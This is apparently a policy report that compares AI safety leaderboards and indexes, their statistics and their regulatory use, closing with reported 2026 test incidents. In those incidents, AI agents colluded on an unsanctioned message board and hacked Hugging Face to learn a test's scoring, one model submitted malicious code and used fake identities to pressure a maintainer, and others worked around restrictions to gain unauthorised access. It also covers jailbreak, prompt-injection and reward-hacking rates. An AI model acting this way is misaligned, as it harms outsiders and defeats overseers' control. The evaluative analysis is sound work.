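Emmerson and colleagues chose more relevant tests for their Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard from September 2026. It covers 18 models and uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted by the Code's four risks.

Answers to the original wording don't count towards the score, because developers may have trained their models on public items. Another model rewrites each request, for example in more casual language, and places it in a realistic scenario with documents and a conversation history. The tested model also has to reconsider its answer. If a benchmark has no fixed scoring rule, two language models grade the answers.

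Users can then choose between two scores. The average counts every version of an item, while the worst-case score counts only the version on which the model did worst. The models' worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower than their averages. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Flash all average about 72 out of 100, but their worst-case scores are 36, 50 and 49. A regulator looking only at averages would miss that it is much easier to get a bad answer from Llama than from the other two by changing the wording.

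Worst-case scores suit measuring misuse risk, because an attacker can rephrase a request until it works. But these scores automatically fall as a leaderboard tests more versions of each request, and grading errors accumulate too, so a worst-case score means little unless the leaderboard reports how many versions it tested.

Rewriting the requests can also change what they test. A human reviewer compared 96 rewritten requests with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm. Only 67% of the manipulation requests did, so a third of them may measure something else.

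A slider lets users include a model's general capability, since a capable model can do more damage when its safeguards fail. The formula is:

s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and w is the weight on capability. Suppose a strong model has a safety score of 88 and a capability score of 60, while a weak one has 72 and 15. With no weight on capability, the strong model leads by 16 points. With w at 0.5, the strong model's adjusted score is 59 and the weak model's is 78. The AI Act doesn't specify which weight to use.

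Emmerson and colleagues say the dashboard isn't meant to certify models as safe or compliant, but readers may miss that. In a survey of 21 users, 20 reported understanding what the score represents, but only 10 reported understanding what it doesn't.

### What METR saw with more access

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings rely mainly on what companies publish, and METR's work on Anthropic suggests how much published information can leave out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, argues that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its own use of its models.

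Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version of the report for METR. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and the internal report was their only source. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

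METR got much more access for a separate assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It analysed internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Access had also led METR to disagree with Anthropic in May, when it found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion of very low risk (METR, 2026).

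A scorecard that graded monitoring from the public report would probably have given Anthropic too much credit. Adding reviewers wouldn't help, because all of them would read the same redacted document. A public scorecard can also give a company too little credit, for instance if the company has good security that it doesn't describe in public. The publisher can't estimate the size of either error, but it could at least mark which practices an outsider with access has confirmed and which rest on the company's word.

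Evidence from access has its own weakness because readers can't check it. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence but couldn't fully describe that evidence. METR takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access to models and free usage.

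Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has similar limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

A regulator can avoid some of these limits by demanding the unredacted documents, which would be better evidence than either a scorecard or the public version of an outside review.

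### Choosing whom to inspect

Public scores are most useful to a regulator before an inspection, because they don't require the developer's cooperation. An inspection will correct a misleading score before any company loses a sale or pays a fine.

The case against using scores to decide which developers to inspect first is that they favour companies with good documents and well-behaved public models, while some of the most serious risks come from unreleased models that developers use internally. Anthropic ranked first in the AI Safety Index in July 2026, so a regulator that started from the bottom of the table would have inspected it last, although METR later found that its models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. That finding doesn't show that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors, because METR hasn't published a comparable assessment of each of them. But being at the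 technical frontier is a reason to inspect a developer whatever its grade.

A regulator that oversees nine developers and can carry out three inspections a year could inspect the most capable developer, the one with the worst safety scores, and one chosen at random from the other seven. Each of those seven would have a one-in-seven chance of being inspected, so a good score would not rule out an inspection.

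### Setting a floor

A minimum score would make clear what developers have to achieve. The Code lets each signatory define the level of risk it considers acceptable, so two developers can comply while applying different limits. A common minimum would remove that freedom, and a small agency could enforce it without judging a long risk report.

But the scoring details can matter more than the floor itself. On the Systemic Risk Index, 13 of the 18 models would pass a floor of 70 on their average score, but only two would pass it on their worst case. Both are made by Anthropic, as is Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two models that grade the answers. The graders agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but that check covered fewer than 100 answers, and a competitor excluded from the market would want a larger one.

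Results can also change with the order of the answer options or with whether the questions are multiple-choice or open. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic gave this warning in a research post. Regulated companies have an interest in discouraging rigid minimum scores, but a regulator can test the warning by running the same questions in both multiple-choice and open formats.

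Once a public benchmark becomes a legal requirement, developers have a much stronger reason to train for it. A legal minimum score based only on the benchmarks in Bench-2-CoP would reward better answers to test questions without measuring attempts to evade human oversight.

The regulator could limit the damage from a bad test by using the floor to trigger further scrutiny. Developers would need an external evaluation before releasing a model that scored below it, and scoring above it would not exempt them from any other duty. A misleadingly low score would then mean some delay and expense for the developer rather than the loss of its market.

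### Proving a breach

An outside publisher usually produces its score before any legal dispute begins, and the developer doesn't control the result, so the score is useful for contradicting a public claim. Suppose a developer states under SB 53 that known jailbreaks can't get weapons instructions from its model, but a leaderboard lists dozens that did. If the publisher has kept the attacks, the answers and the exact model version, the state has a good starting point for a false-statement case.

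A public score alone would rarely be enough evidence. Suppose a developer's framework promises harmful answers in at most 1% of trials, and a publisher records 30 in 1,000, or 3%. The lower end of the Wilson 95% interval is 2.1%, so chance doesn't explain the excess. But an automated judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers could. The developer's lawyers would ask to see the answers, and a publisher that keeps its items and judges secret might refuse to show them.

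The state also has to identify which promise the developer broke. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin accuses Anthropic of writing a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the document as necessary for flexibility. If a developer is legally bound only by its compliance framework, a scorecard that grades its more ambitious safety policy may be grading promises the state can't enforce.

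A regulator should use the score as grounds for demanding records, then repeat the test itself. It should first order the developer to preserve the tested version, its filters and its settings, because a later update could make the original result impossible to reproduce. Human reviewers should read the answers that decide the case. The European Commission can appoint independent experts for this work and request access to the model, so its case wouldn't have to depend on a leaderboard's hidden questions.

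## Where the leaderboards agree and disagree

If several leaderboards rank the same developer first, a buyer may take this as stronger evidence than a single leaderboard's ranking. How much stronger depends on whether the publishers measured the same thing and did so independently.

The table below compares the developers that appear most often. It leaves out Chatbot Arena and the Transparency Index, which don't measure safety, and the truthfulness leaderboards, which measure three different properties. The HELM Safety and Risk Index scores are the ones the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers for the AI Safety Index. The FAR.AI row combines random and expert-guided attacks.

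| Leaderboard and date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta and Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: Very Good | GPT-4o: Good | Gemini 1.5 Pro: Good | Not graded | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta): Good |
| SaferAI, 2025 (higher is better) | 34% | 33% | 20% | 16% | Meta: 21% |
| HELM Safety, May 2026 (higher is better) | Claude Opus 4.7: 0.96 | GPT-5.5: 0.97 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.87 | Grok 4.3: 0.87 | Qwen 3.6 Max (Alibaba): 0.98; GLM 5.1 (Z.ai): 0.81; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 0.80 |
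| Risk Index, May 2026 (lower is better) | Claude Opus 4.7: 34.8 | GPT-5.5: 42.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 57.7 | Grok 4.3: 47.1 | GLM 5.1: 54.5; Qwen 3.6 Max: 56.3; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 60.2 |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 (higher is better) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.65 | Meta: 1.32; Z.ai: 0.88; Alibaba: 0.87; DeepSeek: 0.47 |
| FAR.AI, July 2026, universal jailbreaks in 1,500 attacks | Claude Fable 5: 0 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 249 | Grok 4.5: 448 | Not tested |
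| Gray Swan, December 2026, reward-hacking rate | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0% | Grok 4.7: 50.9% | Z.ai and Moonshot: among the worst |

Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in three rows, while four Claude models represent Anthropic. Some differences between the rows may therefore come from comparing different models.

### Agreement on tiers, disagreement on places

Six of the rows have a result for all four of the main companies. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places among the four in all six rows. Anthropic leads in three, OpenAI leads in two, and they tie in FAR.AI's test. Google beats xAI in four rows, but xAI beats Google on the Risk Index, and they tie on HELM Safety.

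Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. Without ties, the formula is:

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a company's places in the two rankings, and n is the number of companies. A correlation of 1 means the rankings have the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed. The AI Safety Index ranks Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google and xAI. On Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, the first two swap places, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

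With only four companies, a correlation of 0.8 is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. Two publishers that ranked the companies at random would agree at least this well one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders give 0.8 or more.

| Pair of leaderboards | Companies | Rank correlation | Chance that random orders agree at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index and Gray Swan's reward hacking | 4 | 0.80 | 1 in 6 |
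| AI Safety Index and FAR.AI | 4 | 0.95 | 1 in 12 |
| AI Safety Index and SaferAI | 5 | 0.90 | 1 in 24 |
| AI Safety Index and Risk Index | 8 | 0.79 | Less than 1 in 40 |

With only five companies, a change in one company's rank can shift the correlation substantially. The 0.90 in the third row uses the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. In the Winter 2025 edition, which is closer in time to SaferAI's ratings, Meta ranked just behind xAI, and this lowers the correlation to 0.70.

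The eight-company comparison is more informative. The AI Safety Index and the Risk Index both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second, DeepSeek seventh and Mistral eighth. The only difference is that Google and xAI, third and sixth in one ranking, swap places in the other. That swap makes the correlation between the two rankings −0.8 for the middle four companies (Google, Z.ai, Alibaba and xAI). Alibaba's Risk Index score is missing one of the six tests. A typical result on that test would put Alibaba behind Google and change the correlation to −0.4, which is still no sign of agreement.

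The Future of Life Institute also gave its reviewers scores from HELM AIR, which tests whether models refuse requests that break government regulations or company policies, and TrustLLM, which covers six subjects, from truthfulness to privacy. With HELM Safety and the Risk Index, that makes four benchmarks covering the same eight models. Correlations between pairs of benchmarks range from 0.47 to 0.77 and average 0.67. Mistral comes last on all four, which accounts for much of the agreement. Without it, the average falls to 0.49.

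A regulator could use these results to put Mistral on a list for inspection, but a buyer choosing between Google and xAI would get a different answer depending on which leaderboard it used.

### Google's changing results

Google's position depends more on the test and the model version than that of any other company in the table.

| Google model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gray Swan's prompt injection contest with 13 models | Most vulnerable, with 8.5% of attacks succeeding |
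| Gemini 3 Pro | Risk Index, late 2025 | Ninth |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI, July 2026 | 249 universal jailbreaks in 1,500 attacks |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | Gray Swan's prompt injection test, December 2026 | The two best models, at 2.3% and 2.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, December 2026 | 8.0%, behind seven OpenAI and Anthropic models |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | The same reward-hacking test | Worst of 20 models, at 62.8% |

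On prompt injection, time seems to explain most of the change. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the least vulnerable model in the contest, at 0.5%. Gemini 3 Pro also did badly on another Gray Swan test in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time, while an attacker with 100 attempts broke Opus 4.5 63% of the time. iAfrica reports that a year later Google's models led, with Anthropic's close behind. The tests differ, so the percentages don't show how much Google improved, but its ranking clearly changed.

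Gray Swan published its prompt injection and reward hacking results both in December 2026, so timing doesn't explain the contrast between them. Resisting a stranger's hidden instructions and not cheating on a user's task are different properties, and a developer can improve one without improving the other. The contrast is also between different models, so a buyer considering Carbon can't assume it has Neon's cheating rate.

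FAR.AI's result is for an older model, so it isn't evidence against Gemini 4. But Google still did worse than OpenAI in later tests of whether safeguards prevent help with weapons. Gray Swan reports that single attempts to break Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards succeeded 5.7% of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons, compared with 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A single overall rank for Google would hide these differences. A city that shortlisted Argon for its prompt injection result would still need to check Argon's reward hacking score before letting it manage shared files.

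### Tests and partners in common

The publishers often use one another's work. The AI Safety Index has the most borrowed ingredients:

| Ingredient | Where it is used |
|---|---|
| Risk Index, HELM Safety, HELM AIR and TrustLLM | AI Safety Index, current harms |
| SaferAI's criteria and the evidence behind its ratings | AI Safety Index, safety frameworks |
| AILabWatch's list of companies' safety research | AI Safety Index, existential safety |
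| Arena's ranking | AI Safety Index, choice of companies |
| Agent Red Teaming, from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute | Risk Index |
| MASK, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety | Risk Index and Scale AI's own leaderboard |
| FORTRESS, from Scale AI | Artificial Analysis' Safety Index |
| Conversations from attacks on Anthropic's models | HELM Safety |

Agent Red Teaming (ART) is the most widely reused test. Gray Swan says in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* that its own researchers wrote the paper behind it. The Center for AI Safety uses ART for a sixth of its Risk Index, and the AI Safety Index uses the Risk Index as evidence. Anthropic also reports ART results in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat.

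If ART's attacks happened to work unusually well on one developer's models, that developer would look bad in the Risk Index, in the AI Safety Index's evidence and possibly in its own documents. A procurement officer who read all three might mistake one measurement for three separate warnings.

The effect of shared errors can be estimated. If k leaderboards are equally precise and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, their average is only as precise as that of this many independent leaderboards:

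k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With four leaderboards and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.6. Most of the apparent extra evidence disappears.

However, the direct overlap between the AI Safety Index and the Risk Index is small. If reviewers weighted every indicator equally, the Risk Index would be one of nine indicators in one of six domains, or about 2% of the total, and all four borrowed benchmarks would make up about 7%. Including the Risk Index therefore can't explain most of the 0.79 correlation. The overlap with SaferAI is larger because SaferAI's criteria define a whole domain, although the AI Safety Index's own panel does the grading.

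The leaderboards also share partners. Nvidia helped to develop both the list of risks behind Artificial Analysis's Safety Index and most of Gray Swan's benchmarks. Gray Swan sorts its tests of "general risks" into almost exactly the same five areas as that list, and adds four areas for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control. If Nvidia and its partners overlooked a risk, both publishers could easily leave it out, so their agreement on what to test does not show that the list is complete.

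Developers also help with studies that rank their own models. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the prompt injection study by Dziemian and colleagues, along with staff from the US and British government institutes that test AI. Nobody from Google was a co-author, and Google's model came last. Dziemian (2026) says in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that these companies and institutes also helped design the contest. Gray Swan hides the models' names from contestants, which makes it harder for them to favour any developer, and Google later took the lead on Gray Swan's prompt injection test. But a government buyer shouldn't treat Gray Swan's contest and the institutes' work as entirely separate evidence.

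Different leaderboards can grade answers with models from the same developer. HELM Safety uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as one of its two judges, and FAR.AI uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Related judges may miss the same kinds of harmful answer, though this overlap doesn't show that either leaderboard favours OpenAI.

Agreement between leaderboards is most convincing when their tests have little in common. FAR.AI and Gray Swan each wrote their own attacks on weapons safeguards, counted successes differently and tested different model versions, yet both found OpenAI ahead of Google. Their agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI on safety frameworks.

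### A method from company ratings

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. An early version of a study of five rating agencies found an average correlation of 0.61 between their ratings, MIT Sloan reported. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2019), a later version of the study, estimates where the disagreement comes from.

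The researchers sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories to separate three sources of disagreement. Differences in measurement, where agencies assess the same category differently, accounted for 56% of the disagreement. Differences in scope, where one agency covers a category that another leaves out, accounted for 38%. Differences in weights, which set how much each category counts towards the total, accounted for only 6%.

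No study seems to have done this for AI safety rankings. The closest is *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks and how each defines its scores. Solanke found that benchmarks often use the same name for different measurements. For instance, an "attack success rate" may count every successful jailbreak, count each strategy only once, or grade how severe the result was. The catalogue doesn't compare rankings or estimate how much these differences change them.

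The same three headings still help to sort the disagreements between the leaderboards.

### Differences in scope

Google and xAI swap places between the two indexes partly because the indexes differ in scope. The AI Safety Index covers governance, disclosure and real incidents, while the Risk Index covers only tests of model behaviour. Grok 4.3 did far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on two of those tests, refusing dangerous virology questions and avoiding harm in text adventure games, and this was enough to put xAI ahead on the Risk Index.

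Google's results on prompt injection and reward hacking also differ in scope but do not contradict each other. A buyer can use whichever result covers the property it needs.

### Differences in measurement

Measurement differences are harder to spot because the labels match. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.5 out of 100 on the Risk Index's virology test, which means it refused almost none of the dangerous questions. Yet in FAR.AI's test, Google's service blocked at least 80% of plain requests about biological weapons. Both tests cover the same model and broad subject, but the virology test contains requests for expert help with laboratory problems, which also has legitimate uses, while FAR.AI's contains requests for help with weapons. A table with a "biology" column could therefore place Google near the bottom or near the top, depending on which test it used.

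HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, is used in two different tests. The original wraps each request in 16 kinds of attack. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, HELM Safety leaves out the attacks and uses a different judge. A high HarmBench score on HELM Safety is therefore weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks.

Faulty results can matter even more. HELM Safety includes BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro has a recorded accuracy of 0.00. Guessing would get about a third of the answers right, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded 0.96 for Gemini 2.5 Pro six months earlier. The most likely cause is that the scoring software, which requires an exact match, couldn't read the new model's answers. Google's published average of 0.87 leaves out this result, while the other companies' averages include their BBQ results.

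| Treatment of BBQ | Google's average | Google's place among eight |
|---|---|---|
| Left out for Google only, as published | 0.87 | Joint fourth |
| Left out for every company | 0.87 | Sixth |
| Included for every company | 0.70 | Seventh |

Google's place changes by up to three positions without any change in how its model answers harmful requests.

### Differences in weights

Weights seem to matter less, at least for the largest gaps. Google gets a higher letter grade than xAI in all six domains of the AI Safety Index, so no domain weights could reverse their order. On the Risk Index, Google would pass xAI only if ART's weight rose from 17% to more than 44%, with the other five tests sharing the rest equally.

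Smaller gaps depend more on which tests are included and how they are weighted. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 7.5 points on the Risk Index, but without the virology test the lead would be 0.6 points. Weights can also decide the order when models that do better on one test tend to do worse on another, as with harmful answers and over-refusals in FORTRESS.

These examples fit the pattern in ESG ratings, but researchers can't use them to calculate percentages like those of Berg and colleagues. To do that, they would have to run several publishers' tests on the same model versions, then change the scope, measurement and weights one at a time and record how much the scores changed.

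### Reviewers' overall impressions and new model versions

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influences the company's scores in individual categories. The AI Safety Index could have the same problem, since its reviewers see the companies' names and may grade several domains. Anthropic has the best or joint-best letter grade in all six of the AI Safety Index's domains, but the best score on only two of the six tests in the Risk Index. Anthropic's practices may be better in every domain, but the reviewers' overall impression of the company could also have raised some of its grades. The institute could test for this by comparing grades from reviewers who graded one domain with grades from those who graded several.

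Developers replace their models so often that AI leaderboards also disagree from one date to the next, a problem that annual company ratings mostly avoid. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed HELM AIR scores of 0.40 for Grok 4 and 0.55 for Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. By May 2026 their successors, Grok 4.3 and GLM 5.1, scored 0.77 and 0.94, and Z.ai had risen from fifth to first among the seven companies in both sets. The order of those companies changed about as much over six months as it did between benchmarks. The rank correlation between the two dates is 0.51, and the average correlation between different benchmarks in May is 0.49. Part of Z.ai's rise may come from the choice of model, since GLM-4.5-Air was a lighter version and GLM 5.1 was not.

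AI leaderboard publishers could keep different tests but agree to run them on the same model versions in the same month. Buyers would then know that a disagreement came from the tests rather than from a model update. Another response to the disagreement would be to make every publisher use the same method. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this for ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate and discourage improvements. They find that ESG ratings contain useful information despite the noise.

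## Whether scores predict behaviour outside the test

Even if publishers ran all their tests on the same model versions in the same month, the leaderboards could agree with one another and still be poor predictors of how models behave in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem an "evaluation gap" and cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. So a good score doesn't guarantee a low failure rate. Buyers who use scores to choose between models also need to know whether higher-scoring models fail less often, and there is hardly any direct evidence on that.

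### What 210 benchmarks test

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, the broadest survey of safety benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks. They found that 170 (81%) test only for known, predefined risks, for example with a fixed list of jailbreaks, while two looked for risks that nobody had anticipated. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative because one researcher classified each benchmark and a second checked the result.

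They also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, under which an insult and a recipe for a nerve agent each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. In 143 benchmarks (68%), each test ends after the model answers one question. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that such tests miss failures that build up over a long interaction or through a model's stored memory.

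### Similar refusal rates, different exposure

Refusal rates also don't reflect how often people make each kind of request. For each category of harmful request, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share that a model fails to refuse by the category's share of real requests. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from AIR 2024 (the benchmark behind HELM AIR) and request frequencies from WildChat (about a million real chatbot conversations).

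The table in the main text of their paper contains an error. It gives violence a refusal rate of 80.6% and an exposure of 1,150 per 100,000 requests, but those figures and the frequency of 0.79% would give an exposure of only 153. The paper's appendix shows that the main table swapped the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content. With the appendix's figures, the arithmetic works:

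| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |

The refusal rates for sexual content and violence differ by 4 points, but estimated exposure to sexual content is almost ten times as high as exposure to violence.

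Yu and colleagues say that their method preserves the ranking of models, but it does so only within a category, not for the total. Claude 3 Opus has a higher overall refusal rate on AIR 2024 than Haiku (84.4% against 82.7%), but it refuses only 68.8% of requests for sexual content. Across the four categories, Opus would fail to refuse about 2,000 requests per 100,000 and Haiku about 1,280. A buyer would therefore choose Opus based on the benchmark average but Haiku based on the estimated exposure.

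These estimates are rough. AIR 2024 counts only clear refusals, so some "unrefused" requests got an ambiguous answer. WildChat's users may also ask for different things than a city's residents do. And exposure doesn't measure severity, since one useful answer to an extremist could do more harm than a thousand explicit stories. A buyer with logs from an existing chatbot could replace WildChat's frequencies with its own and set a separate limit for rare but dangerous categories.

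### What benchmark developers know about use

Benchmark developers could make such corrections themselves if they knew how organisations used their work. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026. The interviewees hoped people would use benchmarks to track progress, compare models and help hold companies accountable. But they often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks in these ways, or at all. One had published a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but never learned whether model developers had adopted it.

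Those who worked in industry didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They relied on attack testing, user logs and user feedback, which they could keep up to date. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark, and he gave each dataset an estimated expiry date because he expected it to end up in developers' training data. The others cited cost, a lack of new data or a lack of incentive. Five people recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts can't represent the field, but their accounts suggest that one reason benchmarks stop reflecting real use is that the people who could correct them rarely hear what happens outside the test.

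### Safety scores and general capability

A safety score can also fail to predict safe behaviour because it mostly measures how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71%). They then calculated the rank correlation between this capability score and each safety score, with higher safety scores always meaning safer.

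| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting the attacks | −0.31 |
| Machiavelli | Not seeking power in text-based games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
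| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, score better on these tests and advertise the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

The choice of metric can determine whether a safety score tracks a model's accuracy. One measure of overconfidence correlated with the models' accuracy at only 0.20, while another, the Brier score, correlated at 0.96. The Brier score combines the calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right.

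A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still be accurate. A model that knows more probably repeats fewer misconceptions, and its users benefit. But a buyer learns little from such a score that a capability ranking wouldn't show. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

Later results are less uniform. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the knowledge of about 20 models from 2024 and 2025 with their behaviour. Knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. In an expanded sample of 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16. The correlation between knowledge and safety therefore seems to depend on the behaviour measured and the models sampled.

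The same study comes closer than most to testing prediction, because it compares models' scores on one set of tests with their behaviour in another. AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, predicted resistance to jailbreaks fairly well among 19 models, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for knowledge. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, though, so some agreement was likely. None of the study's three main benchmarks clearly predicted which models would avoid blackmail and leaks, but with so few models, the researchers had only about a 35% chance of detecting the kind of relationship they were looking for.

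AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed all three benchmarks. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents' work, it labelled 96% of the harmless records as unsafe. Part of its good AgentHarm score may reflect a lack of skill, and a developer's next model may be more skilled.

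Even refusing harmful requests may not be a single property. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined the results of 81 models on HELM Safety. On three of its four sets of harmful requests, models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, which leaves little room to tell them apart. On the fourth, HarmBench, they passed 67%. The researchers predicted each model's HarmBench answers clearly better with separate numbers for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text than with a single number. This suggests that one general tendency to refuse doesn't explain the results. About a quarter of HarmBench's items concern copyright, so a developer could raise its score considerably without making its model any better at refusing to help with weapons.

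### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attackers seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

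Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid the internet.

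Anthropic has disclosed other cases. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

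In the month of the first incidents, the Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second for safety, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks against either company's model. This contrast has at least three possible explanations.

### Did the rankings miss the behaviour?

The July rankings didn't measure what went wrong in the incidents. FAR.AI tested whether a hostile user could get help with weapons or cyberattacks, but nobody had asked the agents to harm outsiders. The agents had a difficult task and used methods their operators hadn't intended. The AI Safety Index relied mainly on documents and on evidence collected before 3 June.

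The rankings also covered different systems from those in AISI's incident. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation and without the safety classifiers of Fable 5, the model FAR.AI tested. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared in both FAR.AI's ranking and the incident, but AISI had turned off the model's cyber filters.

Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark comes closest to measuring the relevant behaviour, because it includes agents that cross boundaries to finish a task. But it came out in December and tested newer models, after both developers had strong reasons to train against this behaviour. OpenAI's low cheating rate is therefore neither a successful nor a failed prediction of the July attack.

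A test on a more relevant subject might also have missed the problem. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage by four leading models acting as coding assistants in an AI lab. The July incident came from the same institute but involved different models and tasks, so the April result gave little warning of it.

### Do these developers disclose more?

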